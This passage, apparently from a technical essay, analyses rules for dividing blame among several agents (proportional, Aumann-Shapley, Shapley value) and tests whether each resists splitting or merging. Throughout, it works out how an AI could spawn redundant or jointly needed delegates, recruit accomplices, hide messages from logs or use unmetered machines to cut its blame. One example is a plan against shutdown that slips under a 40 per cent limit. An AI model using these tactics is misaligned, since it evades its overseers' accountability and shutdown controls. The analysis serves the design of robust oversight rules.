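For designers who want a rule between the capped-equal and equal-exemption rules, *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) characterises a continuous family that connects the two. In this model, no agent carries more blame than its weight. The rules must be consistent for every pair of agents and meet two conditions when the total changes. If the harm turns out to be smaller than the judge first thought, dividing the lower total with the assigned shares as weights must give the same result as dividing it with the original weights. If the harm turns out to be larger, the judge must be able to keep the existing shares and divide only the increase, using the part of each weight not yet charged.

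With equal treatment of equal weights, these requirements leave a family with one parameter, θ. For finite θ other than zero, agent i's share solves

e^(θxᵢ) − 1 = λ (e^(θwᵢ) − 1),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and makes the shares add up to the total. As θ approaches zero this becomes xᵢ = λwᵢ, the proportional rule. As θ goes to minus infinity it approaches the capped-equal rule, and as θ goes to plus infinity it approaches the equal-exemption rule. Lower values of θ spread the blame more evenly.

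Schlegel proves that the rules with θ at or below zero are exactly those that resist merging when shares are payments, and the rules with θ at or above zero are those that resist splitting. For blame the labels change places. Suppose two agents each have a weight of 2, the total blame is 2, and one of them splits into two agents with a weight of 1. Its share before the split is 1 under every rule in the family. Afterwards its family share is:

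| θ | Rule | Family share after the split | Property for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Capped-equal | 1.33 | Split-proof |
| −0.69 | Intermediate | 1.08 | Split-proof |
| 0 | Proportional | 1 | Neutral |
| 0.69 | Intermediate | 0.92 | Merge-proof |
| +∞ | Equal-exemption | 0.67 | Merge-proof |

The proportional rule is the only rule in the family that is both split-proof and merge-proof. A designer can set θ slightly below zero to penalize splitting while keeping the shares close to proportional. Setting θ slightly above zero reduces the blame on minor contributors, but it also slightly rewards splitting. If θ is neither zero nor infinite, measuring the weights in different units changes the shares unless the designer also rescales θ.

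According to the paper, AI models generated its proof ideas, and humans posed the question and verified the results, among other work. The older criterion in de Frutos supports the part that matters for splitting: xᵢ is concave in wᵢ when θ is negative and convex when θ is positive.

### Sharing losses on an exchange

Schlegel and Mamageishvili's *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) applies these ideas to a burden that traders might try to avoid by splitting their accounts. On perpetual futures exchanges, traders bet on an asset's price through contracts that never expire, often with positions much larger than their collateral. After a sharp price move, a losing trader's collateral may not cover the loss. If the exchange's insurance fund can't cover it either, the exchange forcibly reduces winning traders' positions.

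The paper's rules specify the position each account keeps, which is an award. The burden is the reduction, which is the original position minus what the account keeps. Positions add up when an account splits, so if splitting can't raise the total a trader keeps, it can't lower the trader's total reduction. "Split-proof" therefore means the same in the paper as it does for blame, if we read the reductions as blame shares. Among rules that depend only on the size of each position, the split-proof ones range from proportional reductions to equal reductions capped at the size of the position, as they do for blame.

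The result changes when the rule also uses each account's equity, the money behind its position. Under a rule called water-filling, the exchange picks a maximum ratio of position to equity and cuts every account above that ratio down to it. This excuses the other accounts completely, but the rule is still split-proof because it gives an exemption per unit of equity, not per agent as the equal-exemption rule does. A trader who opens a second account must divide the same equity between the two, and so gains no extra exemption.

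Blame rules could use the same device. Suppose A and B, with weights of 6 and 4, each have one unit of some allowance, such as a fixed computing budget, and the rule grants an equal exemption per unit of allowance. With a total blame of 5, the exemption is 2.5 per unit, so A carries 3.5 and B carries 1.5, as under the ordinary equal-exemption rule. If A splits into two agents, each with a weight of 3 and half a unit of allowance, each has an exemption of 1.25 and carries 1.75. The family share stays at 3.5 instead of falling to 2.67, as it would under the ordinary rule. An uneven split can raise the family share. If the two agents have weights of 5 and 1 but equal allowances, the smaller one can't use its whole exemption, and the family share rises to about 3.67. This protection works only if A has to divide its own allowance among its delegates. If every new delegate receives a fresh unit,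 the rule becomes the ordinary equal-exemption rule.

Schlegel and Mamageishvili also consider traders who close a position and immediately reopen it, which resets the recorded entry price but leaves the position and equity unchanged. They show that if a rule satisfies consistency, equal treatment and the condition on reduced totals, and traders can never gain by doing this, then the rule must ignore entry prices. A blame rule that is lenient towards agents with a clean record would have a similar weakness, because a new delegate has no record.

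Proportional reduction is the only rule in its class that is both split-proof and merge-proof. It also gives the most equal percentage reductions, but it leaves the exchange with more risk than water-filling does, because it doesn't make larger percentage cuts to the accounts most likely to fail next. A replay of the 10 October 2025 market crash on the exchange Hyperliquid covered 18 markets. In it, a range of rules between these two did better than the actual allocation on both fairness and risk. The replay compared only how the rules divided the burden, so the claim that they resist splitting rests on the proofs.

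### When blame cannot be divided

Some penalties can't be divided into the fractions that the proportional rule produces. Ju and colleagues note that no neutral rule remains if the shares must be whole numbers. Suppose a designer will suspend exactly one of the agents that caused a harm, and A has a weight of 6 and B a weight of 4. If the designer suspends the agent with the largest weight, A can avoid suspension by splitting into two agents with a weight of 3 each, and B is suspended instead. No other deterministic choice is neutral either, because the theorem requires A to bear 60 per cent of the penalty and it can only bear all or none.

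A lottery restores neutrality. If each agent's chance of suspension is proportional to its weight, someone in A's family is suspended with probability 0.6 whether or not A splits, although A's own chance drops to 0.3 if it splits.

Moulin found the same need for chance in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (2008), which studies a machine that runs jobs one at a time for users who want to finish early. If the shortest job runs first, a user with a six-hour job waits for another user's four-hour job and finishes after ten hours. The user can finish after six hours by splitting the work into two three-hour jobs. If the longest job runs first, two users with three-hour jobs wait behind the four-hour job, but they can go ahead of it by merging theirs. Moulin proved that under every deterministic schedule, users can sometimes gain by splitting or merging jobs.

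His solution picks the job that runs last at random, with probabilities proportional to length, and then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. The user with six hours of work finishes after ten hours with probability 0.6 and after six hours with probability 0.4, an average of 8.4 hours. Splitting the work into two three-hour jobs leaves those probabilities unchanged, because one of the two runs last with probability 0.3 + 0.3. The result holds for users who care only about their expected wait.

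## Measures of contribution that add up when an agent splits

The proportional rule is neutral only if a family's weights add up to the original agent's weight. The uniqueness theorem for that rule takes the weights as given, so it assumes they do. In practice, a judge has to measure something about each agent to get the weights, and many natural measures don't add up when an agent splits.

Suppose each agent i makes a contribution cᵢ that does add up, such as hours of work, and the judge converts it into a weight with a function f that is never negative. Agent i's share of the total blame E is then

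xᵢ = f(cᵢ) / [f(c₁) + … + f(cₙ)] × E.

The rule is split-proof exactly when f is subadditive, meaning that f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Let F be the total weight of one family and R the total weight of everyone else. The family share of the blame is F/(F + R), which rises with F whenever R is positive. If an agent with contribution a + b splits into parts a and b, F changes from f(a + b) to f(a) + f(b), and R stays the same. If f is subadditive, the split therefore cannot lower the family share. If the inequality fails for some a and b, an agent with contribution a + b can lower its family share by splitting into those parts, provided some outsider has a positive weight. A split into more than two parts is a series of splits into two, so it needs no separate condition.

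Reversing the inequality in the same argument shows that the rule is merge-proof exactly when f is superadditive, meaning that f(a + b) ≥ f(a) + f(b). Neutrality requires f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Since f is never negative, it must then be a constant multiple of the contribution, which gives the proportional rule again.

With contributions of 6 and 4, A's family share changes as follows when A splits into two parts of 3:

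| Weight given to a contribution c | A's share before | Family share after |
|---|---|---|
| c | 60% | 60% |
| c² | 36/52 = 69% | 18/34 = 53% |
| √c | 55% | 63% |
| c + 1 | 58% | 62% |

Some functions are neither subadditive nor superadditive. Rounding hours of work to the nearest whole number is an example, although always rounding up is subadditive and always rounding down is superadditive. With rounding to the nearest hour, an agent that worked for 1.4 hours has a weight of 1, two delegates that worked for 0.7 hours each have a combined weight of 2, and four that worked for 0.35 hours each have a combined weight of 0.

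A designer may have good reasons to choose a function that isn't additive. *Endowment additivity and the weighted proportional rules for adjudicating conflicting claims* (Harless, 2017) studies rules that pay people in proportion to a weight, which can be almost any function of their claim's size. Harless argues that some claims are not divisible. A small claim may be eligible for a small-claims court when a large one is not, and people who spread their income across several jobs should stay in the same tax bracket. A designer might similarly hold that deleting a thousand files is more than ten times as bad as deleting a hundred, and choose a superadditive f. But a tax office can apply its brackets to a person's whole income because it knows which jobs belong to that person. A judge who sees ten agents that each deleted a hundred files needs to know whether they are one family before applying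 f to their total.

### Probabilities and counterfactual tests

Suppose A and B each try to leak a password, and one success is enough to cause the harm. Their attempts are independent, and A succeeds with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.5. If we weight blame by these probabilities, A's share is 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. A then splits into two agents that each succeed independently with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so together they are as dangerous as A was. But their weights add up to 1, so their combined share of the blame rises to 1/1.5 = 0.67.

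This measure is split-proof when the delegates are alternatives to one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. It isn't merge-proof, since the two agents can return to a share of 0.60 by merging.

When attempts are independent, their probabilities of failure multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the measure −log(1 − p) adds up. In base 2, it is the number of times an agent halves the chance of escaping the harm. A has a weight of 2 because it leaves a one-in-four chance of escape, and B has a weight of 1, so A's share is 2/3. After the split, each member of A's family has a weight of 1, and the family's share is still 2/3.

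The logarithm works only if the attempts are independent. Suppose A tosses a coin to choose which of two delegates will make the attempt, and the chosen one succeeds with probability 0.75. Each delegate then has a 0.375 chance of success and a logarithmic weight of about 0.68. The family's total weight falls from 2 to 1.36, and its share falls from 0.67 to 0.58. Plain probabilities add up correctly here, because the two delegates can't both succeed. If instead the delegates always succeed or fail together, with probability 0.75 of success, each has a weight of 2 and the family's share rises to 0.80. The judge therefore has to know how the delegates coordinate, which the AI controls. The logarithm is also infinite for an agent that makes the harm certain, so it can't divide the blame for the one-copy archive.

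Measures that add up are harder still to find when the task needs every delegate. Suppose one delegate must find the password and another must send it. If they succeed with probabilities p and q, the family succeeds with probability pq. Let f(p) be the weight of an agent that succeeds with probability p. For the weights to add up, f(pq) must equal f(p) + f(q). Setting q = 1 gives f(1) = 0, so a delegate that is certain to do its part has no weight. If more reliable agents never have less weight than less reliable ones, then every agent's weight is zero. So no useful measure of each delegate's own reliability adds up across steps that must all succeed.

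Lawyers often start from the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. An agent's score on this test is the harm it alone could have prevented, so in the two-copy archive A and B each score 1 and carry half the blame. If A splits into two redundant delegates, both score zero, because if either had held back, the other would still have wiped A's copy. B then carries all the blame. If both delegates are needed to wipe the copy, each scores 1 and their combined share rises to 2/3. An AI that knows the judge uses this test can therefore avoid blame by making its delegates redundant.

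Partial redundancy also lets the AI reduce its share of the blame. In the password example, the probability of a leak is 0.875. A could have reduced it by 0.375 and B by 0.125, so A's share is 0.75. If A splits into two agents, each with a success rate of 0.5, then each of the three agents, including B, could have reduced the probability by only 0.125. The family share falls to 0.67, and it approaches 0.58 as A divides its attempt among more independent delegates.

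Measuring the harm that an agent could cause alone has the opposite weakness. In the one-copy archive, A and B each score 1. If A splits into two redundant delegates, each delegate also scores 1, and the family's share of the blame rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If corrupting the archive takes both delegates together, each scores 0 and B carries all the blame.

In *Axiomatizations of the proportional Shapley value*, Besner (2019) uses this stand-alone measure but restricts the kind of split. The parts' stand-alone values must add up to the original's, and in any group that contains only one of the parts, that part must add exactly its stand-alone value. Besner gives the example of someone who used to play an online game full-time and now plays part-time under several cover names, for the same total hours.

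The proportional Shapley value resists such splits because it divides each dividend in proportion to the members' stand-alone values. In Besner's example, three districts share the cost of a ring road, and the builder's discounts for larger orders create negative dividends. District C has 11 kilometres of the road and A has 13, so C gets 11/24 of any discount that depends on these two. If C splits into districts with 5 and 6 kilometres, they still get 11/24 between them, and their total cost stays at 1,036.90 million. The ordinary Shapley value would lower it. The result covers delegates that each do a separable portion of the work, but not redundant delegates, whose stand-alone values add up to more than the original agent's, or jointly needed ones, whose stand-alone values may be zero.

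### Quantities, market shares and fault

Tonnes of waste and numbers of deleted files add up because splitting an agent only changes which agent each unit is counted against. Sales add up too, and courts have used them to divide liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered injuries to women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many firms had made it, and the women often couldn't find out which one had supplied their mothers. The court held each manufacturer liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the doses the mothers took.

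A firm's market share is roughly the probability that it supplied a particular mother. If only one firm supplied her, the firms' probabilities can be added together. When a manufacturer with 20 per cent of the market divides its sales between two subsidiaries, their shares still add up to 20 per cent.

The exception for firms that can prove they didn't supply the drug weakens this protection. Suppose the court uses national market shares, and a firm with 20 per cent of the market splits into an eastern and a western firm with 10 per cent each. If the mother bought the drug in the east, the western firm can prove that it didn't supply her, and the two firms together pay only 10 per cent of the damages. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court used the national market but refused to excuse firms that could prove they hadn't supplied the plaintiff, so splitting this way wouldn't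 reduce what they owed.

Degrees of fault generally don't add up to the original total when an agent splits. Judge Learned Hand's formula of 1947 treats someone as negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. An agent is therefore negligent if it skips a safety check that costs 10 and would have prevented an expected loss of 16. But if two delegates each handle half the work, and each would need its own check at a cost of 10 to prevent an expected loss of 8, neither is negligent for skipping it. On a scale that scores recklessness from 0 to 10, copying a reckless agent doubles the total score, because the copy is just as reckless as the original.

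### Harm that depends on total amounts

The amounts that agents contribute can add up even when the harms they would cause separately don't. Suppose A releases 9 units of a pollutant, B releases 16, and the harm is the total amount to the power 1.5. A alone would cause a harm of 27 and B alone would cause 64, but together they cause 25^1.5 = 125. Since all the units are the same, the simplest solution is to assign each one the average harm of 5. A is then responsible for 45 and B for 80. If A divides its 9 units between delegates that release 4 and 5, they are responsible for 20 and 25, which add up to A's original 45.

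Aumann-Shapley sharing extends this to contributions of different kinds. Imagine that all contributions grow from zero to their full amounts at the same pace. At each point, calculate the marginal harm of a little more of one kind, and average it over the whole process. Every unit of that kind then carries the same blame:

pⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂qⱼ (tq) dt,

where C is the harm as a function of the amounts q = (q₁, …, qₘ), and t runs from 0 (no contributions) to 1 (full contributions). For the pollutant, the marginal harm is 1.5 × √(25t) = 7.5√t, and its average over t is 5. An agent's blame is its amount of each kind multiplied by the blame per unit. The shares add up to the total harm, because each one collects that agent's part of the growth in harm from t = 0 to t = 1.

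Suppose A supplies 6 stolen email accounts, C supplies 3, and B supplies software that sends 4 spam messages from each account. The harm is 9 × 4 = 36 messages. As the contributions grow from zero to their full size, the marginal harm of another account rises from 0 to 4 messages. The average is 2, so each account adds 2 messages to its supplier's blame. A is blamed for 12 messages, C for 6, and B for the remaining 18. If A divides its accounts among delegates, each account still adds 2, so A and its delegates are blamed for 12 in total and the blame on B and C doesn't change.

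When contributions come in whole units, the same idea can be applied by treating each unit as a separate player and calculating its Shapley value. An agent's share is the sum of its units' values. In the pollution example there are 25 interchangeable units, so each has a value of 5 and A's share is 45. The ordinary Shapley value, with A and B as the only players, gives A 44. Reassigning a unit to a delegate doesn't change the set of units.

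Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, proved that the discrete version is the only method for whole units that meets three conditions. Additivity requires that if a harm is the sum of two others, such as lost files and downtime, dividing each and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the total. The dummy condition applies the null-agent requirement to amounts, so an agent whose units never change the harm gets no blame. The third condition is that agents never gain by merging or splitting their amounts. The theorem applies directly to blame because it concerns costs, which agents also want to keep low.

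Each condition rules out a plausible alternative measure. For instance, a judge could ignore the differences between kinds of unit and divide the harm in proportion to the number each agent contributed. This is additive and resists splitting, but if A sent 6 harmful commands, B sent 4 and C sent 10 that only read a log, C would carry half the blame. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) describes the underlying conflict between two principles. The first, which the dummy condition follows, is that people shouldn't pay for costs they don't cause. The second is that equal amounts should cost the same, which is why sending a letter to a remote village costs no more than sending one across a city.

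If additivity were not required, a judge could weight each agent's amount by the marginal harm of the last unit of its kind. This rule also resists splitting and assigns no blame for harmless units, as long as the last unit of at least one kind affects the harm. The ordinary Shapley value would qualify if the condition on merging and splitting were dropped.

Sprumont also proved a version of the theorem with a different third condition, which requires that when members of a group contribute units that are perfect substitutes, their combined share depends only on their total amount. Moulin studied the same protection against transfers for claims, where it also allowed mixtures of equal and proportional division. In Sprumont's setting, this condition and the other two allow only Aumann-Shapley sharing.

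For divisible amounts, Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, proved similar theorems in 1982. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, points out that these theorems apply only to smooth cost functions, although many realistic ones have kinks. Suppose two chemicals react in equal amounts, so the harm equals the smaller quantity, and A supplies 4 litres of one while B supplies 4 litres of the other. At every stage, adding a little of one chemical alone does not change the harm, but removing a little of either reduces it, so there is no single marginal harm to average. Haimanko's solution averages over small random changes in the mixture, and here assigns A and B 2 units of blame each. He proves that it is the only mechanism that meets the usual conditions for two classes of functions, one of which is the piecewise linear functions. One of those conditions, consistency, requires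 that subdividing a commodity, however finely, does not change its price.

The same example shows that resistance to splitting does not protect against other manipulations. If A pours in a fifth litre, the harm stays at 4 because the extra litre has nothing to react with. But B's chemical is now the scarcer one at every stage of the process, so adding more of A's chemical never increases the harm. A's blame therefore drops from 2 to 0, and B bears all 4.

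### Credit for limiting the damage

In Sprumont's setting, the cost depends only on how much of each kind of unit the agents contribute. Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, also let the cost depend on who takes part. For example, an agent that causes no pollution might own a machine that cleans it up cheaply, and a rule may reward that agent with a negative share. They prove that infinitely many rules in this wider setting resist splitting and merging of amounts. These rules differ in how much they reward agents for making their abilities available. At one extreme, the public Aumann-Shapley rule treats all abilities as available from the start and never rewards agents for them. The private rule does reward agents for their abilities, because it treats each unit together with its owner's abilities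 as one player.

The rules differ less when all units are alike and the cost is a function of their total multiplied by a function of the number of participants. Under every rule that resists splitting and ignores costless units, each agent with a positive amount then pays the same price per unit, and only the reward for agents that contribute nothing except their abilities varies between rules.

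Most of these rules fail if an agent can hide its abilities. In one of Bahel and Trudeau's examples, firm 1 emits 3 units of pollution and firm 2 emits 2. Firm 1 can clean up any unit at a cost of 1, while an outside contractor charges 2. The total cost is 5, and the private rule charges each firm 2.5. Each of firm 1's units brings the cleaning machine with it, and at least one of them arrives before a given unit of firm 2's in three quarters of the possible orders. Firm 2's unit costs 1 to clean in those orders and 2 in the rest, so firm 2 pays an average of 1.25 per unit.

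Firm 1 then moves the machine to a subsidiary, so the machine no longer arrives with firm 1's units. A unit now benefits only if the subsidiary arrives before it, which happens half the time, so the price rises to 1.5 per unit. The polluting part of firm 1 pays 4.5, firm 2 pays 3, and the subsidiary receives 2.5. Firm 1 and its subsidiary therefore pay 2 in total instead of 2.5. Under the public rule, every unit costs 1 before and after the change, so firm 1 pays 3 and firm 2 pays 2. Bahel and Trudeau prove that, under their other conditions, only the public rule also resists this kind of split.

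A blame rule that gives agents credit for being able to contain damage therefore gives an AI a reason to put that ability into a separate delegate. The public rule prevents this but gives no such credit, so agents have less reason to develop such abilities or offer them to others.

Bahel and Trudeau also consider splits that leave the splitter's total unchanged but help someone else. In one example, agent 1 pays 4 whether or not it splits, but the split reduces agent 2's payment from 2 to 1. Agent 2 would therefore pay agent 1 to split. Ruling this out requires every outsider's share to stay the same too, as it does under the proportional rule when the delegates' weights add up to the splitter's original weight. Without this requirement, an AI might create delegates to reduce an accomplice's share of the blame.

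### What to measure for AI delegates

The simplest measure for software agents is the number of actions, such as commands or messages. The delegates' counts add up to the original agent's count if together they issue exactly the commands it would have issued. But an agent can lower its count by putting a hundred deletions into one script and running it with a single command. It can also lower its share by raising another agent's count. If A takes 6 steps and B takes 4, A's share is 60 per cent. If A persuades B to divide its work into 14 smaller steps, A's share drops to 30 per cent, below the 40 per cent limit in the shutdown example, without A creating any delegates. If the judge counts messages between A's own delegates, extra messages would raise the family's count, which gives the family a reason to communicate through channels that the log doesn't cover.

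Computing time is harder to repackage, adds up across separate runs, and can be measured by the hardware's owner without relying on the agents' reports. But it is a poor guide to harm, since a command that erases an archive may take a fraction of a second. An AI can also delegate the harmful step to a smaller model that needs a tenth of the computation, do its planning before the period the judge examines, run delegates on unmetered machines, or choose accomplices that use a lot of computing power for unrelated reasons.

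Measuring the effect on the outcome removes the benefit of most padding, because useless steps change nothing. But the results of the but-for and stand-alone tests depend on whether the delegates are redundant or jointly needed, and the AI can design the delegates with the test in mind. Aumann-Shapley sharing combines amounts with effects. Its dummy condition excludes harmless steps only if the judge classes them as a different kind from the harmful ones. If B's trivial commands count as the same kind as A's deletions, both carry the same blame per unit.

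When a harm comes in separate units with one responsible agent each, a judge can count the damage itself, such as the files each agent deleted according to the storage system's records. These counts add up, and an agent can't reduce its count without doing less damage or attributing the damage to someone outside its family. The two-copy archive has no such units, because the whole loss occurs only once both copies are gone. Preventing a shutdown has no such units either. For these harms, the judge must use the agents' inputs, with the problems described above, or work directly from the harm function.

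## The Shapley value when one agent becomes several

Friedenberg and Halpern recommend the Shapley value for a judge who works directly from the harm function. They first measure how much blame each group of agents bears, then divide the whole group's blame among its members.

Their measure builds on a definition for single agents by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. An agent bears blame to the extent that another action would have made the outcome less likely, but bears less if that action would have been burdensome. This works badly for groups. Suppose 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would have changed almost nothing and he bears almost no blame, even though the fishermen together wiped out the fish.

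Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what a group could have achieved by coordinating. For each alternative that the group could have brought about, they calculate

δ × (N − c) / N,

where δ is the drop in the probability of the harm, c is the extra cost to the group, and N is a constant that sets how much costs matter. The group's blame is the highest value over all its alternatives. If the fishermen share no language, coordinating would have cost so much that their blame is close to zero. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, it is high.

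The method for dividing the whole group's blame relies on Young's 1985 proof that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying three axioms. These are efficiency (the shares add up to the fixed total), symmetry (anonymity) and strong monotonicity, under which an agent's share never falls if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises.

They illustrate the result with a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Everyone thinks the bill should pass, but five members vote no and it fails. The first member believed that each of the others had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost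 only 500, the committee's blame would be the same but her share would rise to 0.120. If social pressure had added only 3n points, the committee's blame would fall to 0.317 while her share rose to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the group has fewer other ways to pass the bill.

An AI can use coordination costs to reduce the total blame before anyone divides it. Suppose a sole culprit could have avoided the harm at no cost, so its blame is 1. If it instead acts through two delegates that can barely communicate, with a coordination cost of 600 and N equal to 1,000, their combined blame is 0.4. A designer can prevent this by setting the cost of coordination within a family to zero, but must then know which agents belong to it. The calculations below assume that the total stays the same when an agent splits.

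### First and last arrivals

Suppose A splits into a family of k agents, including itself, and B is the only outsider. If the delegates are redundant, the first family member to arrive in the Shapley value's random order supplies all of A's part, and the others add nothing. If they are all needed, A's part is complete only when the last member arrives.

We find the family's share by counting the orders in which the agents can arrive. In the two-copy archive, where the loss requires both A's part and B's, a redundant family carries the blame only if B arrives before every member. Each of the k + 1 agents is equally likely to arrive first, so this happens with probability 1/(k + 1). A jointly needed family carries the blame unless B arrives last, so its probability of blame is k/(k + 1).

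The results are reversed in the one-copy archive, where either part is enough. A redundant family gets the blame unless B comes first, and a jointly needed family gets it only if B comes last.

| Harm | Family share if redundant | Family share if jointly needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-copy archive (both parts needed) | falls from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1) | rises from 1/2 to k/(k + 1) |
| One-copy archive (either part enough) | rises from 1/2 to k/(k + 1) | falls from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1) |

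In the shutdown example, a 40 per cent limit on the family share forbade the plan under equal division, however many delegates the AI created. The same limit is not enough under the Shapley value. If the plan needs both the AI and its accomplice, one redundant delegate cuts the family share to 1/3, which is below the limit. The accomplice then carries 2/3 of the blame, although it does exactly what it did before. The AI can make a delegate redundant just by giving it the same access and instructions.

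The reduction is larger when the harm requires more outsiders. Suppose it requires A and all of m outsiders. If A becomes a redundant family of k agents, the family carries the blame only when every outsider arrives before any family member. This happens in one of the (m+k choose k) equally likely ways to place the family in the order, so the family's share falls from 1/(m + 1) to 1/(m+k choose k). With three outsiders, one redundant delegate cuts the share from 25 to 10 per cent, and a second cuts it to 5 per cent. With nine outsiders, one delegate cuts it from 10 to 1.8 per cent.

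No split into k agents can cut the share by a larger factor, provided that an extra agent never reduces the harm. To see this, let n be the number of agents before the split, and consider only the orders in which the family arrives as an unbroken block. In those orders, the family adds exactly what A would have added. They make up a fraction

k! n! / (n + k − 1)!

of all orders, and the family's charges in the other orders can't be negative. The family therefore keeps at least this fraction of A's old share, and the example with m outsiders reaches the minimum. For a family of two, the fraction is 2/(n + 1).

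A designer who knows that there were two original agents, and that the AI created at most one delegate, could use this floor to correct for splitting. The family keeps at least two thirds of the AI's original share, so limiting the family's share to 26 per cent ensures that the AI's share before the split was below 40 per cent. Without a cap on the number of delegates, the floor falls toward zero and the designer cannot make this correction.

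The fishermen example can also fall between the extremes of "all needed" and "any one enough". Suppose each of the 100 takes one boatload too many, and ten extra boatloads are enough to kill the lake. Each fisherman then carries 1 per cent of the blame. If one of them divides his boatload equally between two delegates, the delegates are jointly needed, because half a boatload never makes a difference by itself. They carry blame only if the second of them arrives when exactly nine outsiders are present. The probability of this is 20/10,100, so their combined share is about 0.2 per cent. If the delegates were redundant instead, their combined share would be about 1.8 per cent. With a threshold of 91 boatloads, the two figures would be swapped.

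### Harms that duplicate or reinforce one another

Redundant delegates have a simple effect on any harm function. Let z(c) be the average harm that A adds to a group of c outsiders. Before the split, A is equally likely to find any number of outsiders present, from 0 to n − 1, so its Shapley share is the plain average of z(0), …, z(n − 1). After the split, only the first family member to arrive adds anything, and the larger the family is, the earlier its first member tends to arrive. The family share is still an average of the same numbers, but the weight on z(c) becomes

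k × (n−1 choose c) / [(n + k − 1) × (n+k−2 choose c)],

which shifts toward small groups as k grows.

In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) derive these weights for sellers who can copy their data under several names. In their example, a seller adds 3 to the empty group, 2 on average to a group of one, and 1 to a group of two. The three weights start at 1/3 each, which gives the seller a share of 2. One copy changes the weights to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the seller's total share rises to 7/3. More copies bring it closer to 3, the value of the seller's data alone, but each new copy adds less than the one before.

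Han and colleagues' theorem covers submodular functions, where an agent never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. For these functions, the combined Shapley share of an agent and its copies rises with every copy. When the shares are blame, this penalizes copying, so if harms duplicate one another, as in the one-copy archive, redundant delegates increase the family's blame. Han and colleagues also design payment rules under which copies never raise a seller's total payment. Applied to blame, such rules would remove the penalty and could reward copying.

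If A instead adds more harm to larger groups, as in the two-copy archive, splitting lowers the family's share because it shifts the weights toward small groups. In either case, the share approaches v(A), the harm A could cause alone, as the family grows, because some member almost always arrives before all the outsiders.

Han and colleagues also consider copies with small changes made to avoid detection, each of which adds at most ε to the value of a group that already contains another copy. A family of k such agents receives at most kε more than exact copies would. So if splitting into exact copies reduces an AI's blame, small differences between the delegates would do little to restore it.

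Delegates that are all needed have the opposite effect. The last family member tends to arrive later as the family grows, so the weights shift toward large groups. The family's share approaches v(N) − v(N∖A), the harm that A could have prevented by holding back.

With a single outsider, A's Shapley share is halfway between these two limits. If the limits differ, one kind of delegate lowers the family share and the other raises it. An AI with one accomplice can therefore always reduce its blame by splitting, unless the harm the two cause together equals the sum of the harms each would cause alone. To choose the right kind of delegate, the AI only needs to know whether it could have caused more harm alone than it could have prevented.

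### A test using dividends

Many delegates are neither redundant nor jointly needed. We can find how any split affects the family share by using dividends, the parts of a harm that arise only when every member of a given group acts.

After the split, consider a group T with r family members and s outsiders, and let d(T) be its dividend. The Shapley value divides d(T) equally among the r + s members, so the family receives r/(r + s) of it. Before the split, A stood in for all r family members, so the same part of the harm belonged to a group of s + 1 agents and A received 1/(s + 1) of it. The difference is

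r/(r + s) − 1/(s + 1) = s(r − 1) / [(s + 1)(s + r)].

Adding up all the groups gives the change in the family share:

change = Σ d(T) × s(r − 1) / [(s + 1)(s + r)].

The factor is zero for groups with no outsiders or only one family member, and positive for groups with at least one outsider and at least two family members. Splitting therefore lowers the family's blame if the negative dividends of these mixed groups outweigh the positive ones in effect, and raises it if the positive ones outweigh the negative. The family's blame stays the same if these dividends are all zero or their effects cancel.

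When a family of two shares blame with one outsider, splitting changes the family's share by 1/6 of the dividend of all three agents. In the two-copy archive with redundant delegates, A₁ and B have a dividend of 1, and so do A₂ and B. These add up to twice the loss, so the dividend of all three agents is −1, and the family's share falls by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3. If both delegates are needed, the only nonzero dividend is that of all three agents, which is 1, so the family's share rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3.

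Partly redundant delegates can have a smaller effect. In the password example, where A succeeds with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.5, A's Shapley share is 0.5625 out of a total of 0.875, or 64 per cent. If A splits into two agents that each succeed with probability 0.5, the three agents' dividend is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The family share rises by a sixth of this, to about 0.583, or 67 per cent of the total. Under the but-for test, the same split lowered A's share.

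In the pollution example (9 units from A, 16 from B, and a harm equal to the total to the power 1.5), A's Shapley share is 44. If A splits its release equally between two delegates, the dividend of the three agents is

125 − 27 − 2 × 92.82 + 2 × 9.55 + 64 ≈ −4.54,

so the family share falls by about 0.76, to 43.24. Splitting the 9 units more finely lowers it further, but never below about 42.42. Redundancy is more effective. If A has two delegates that could each release all 9 units, although the family releases only 9 in total, its share falls to 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 61 = 38.33.

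The effect of splitting can depend on the exponent. If the harm is the square of the total amount, expanding the square produces only terms that involve one or two agents. No group of three has a dividend, so dividing an agent's amount among delegates doesn't change the blame they share under the Shapley value. If the harm is the cube of the total, each group of three has a positive dividend, so splitting an amount between two delegates raises their combined share.

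### When merging pays

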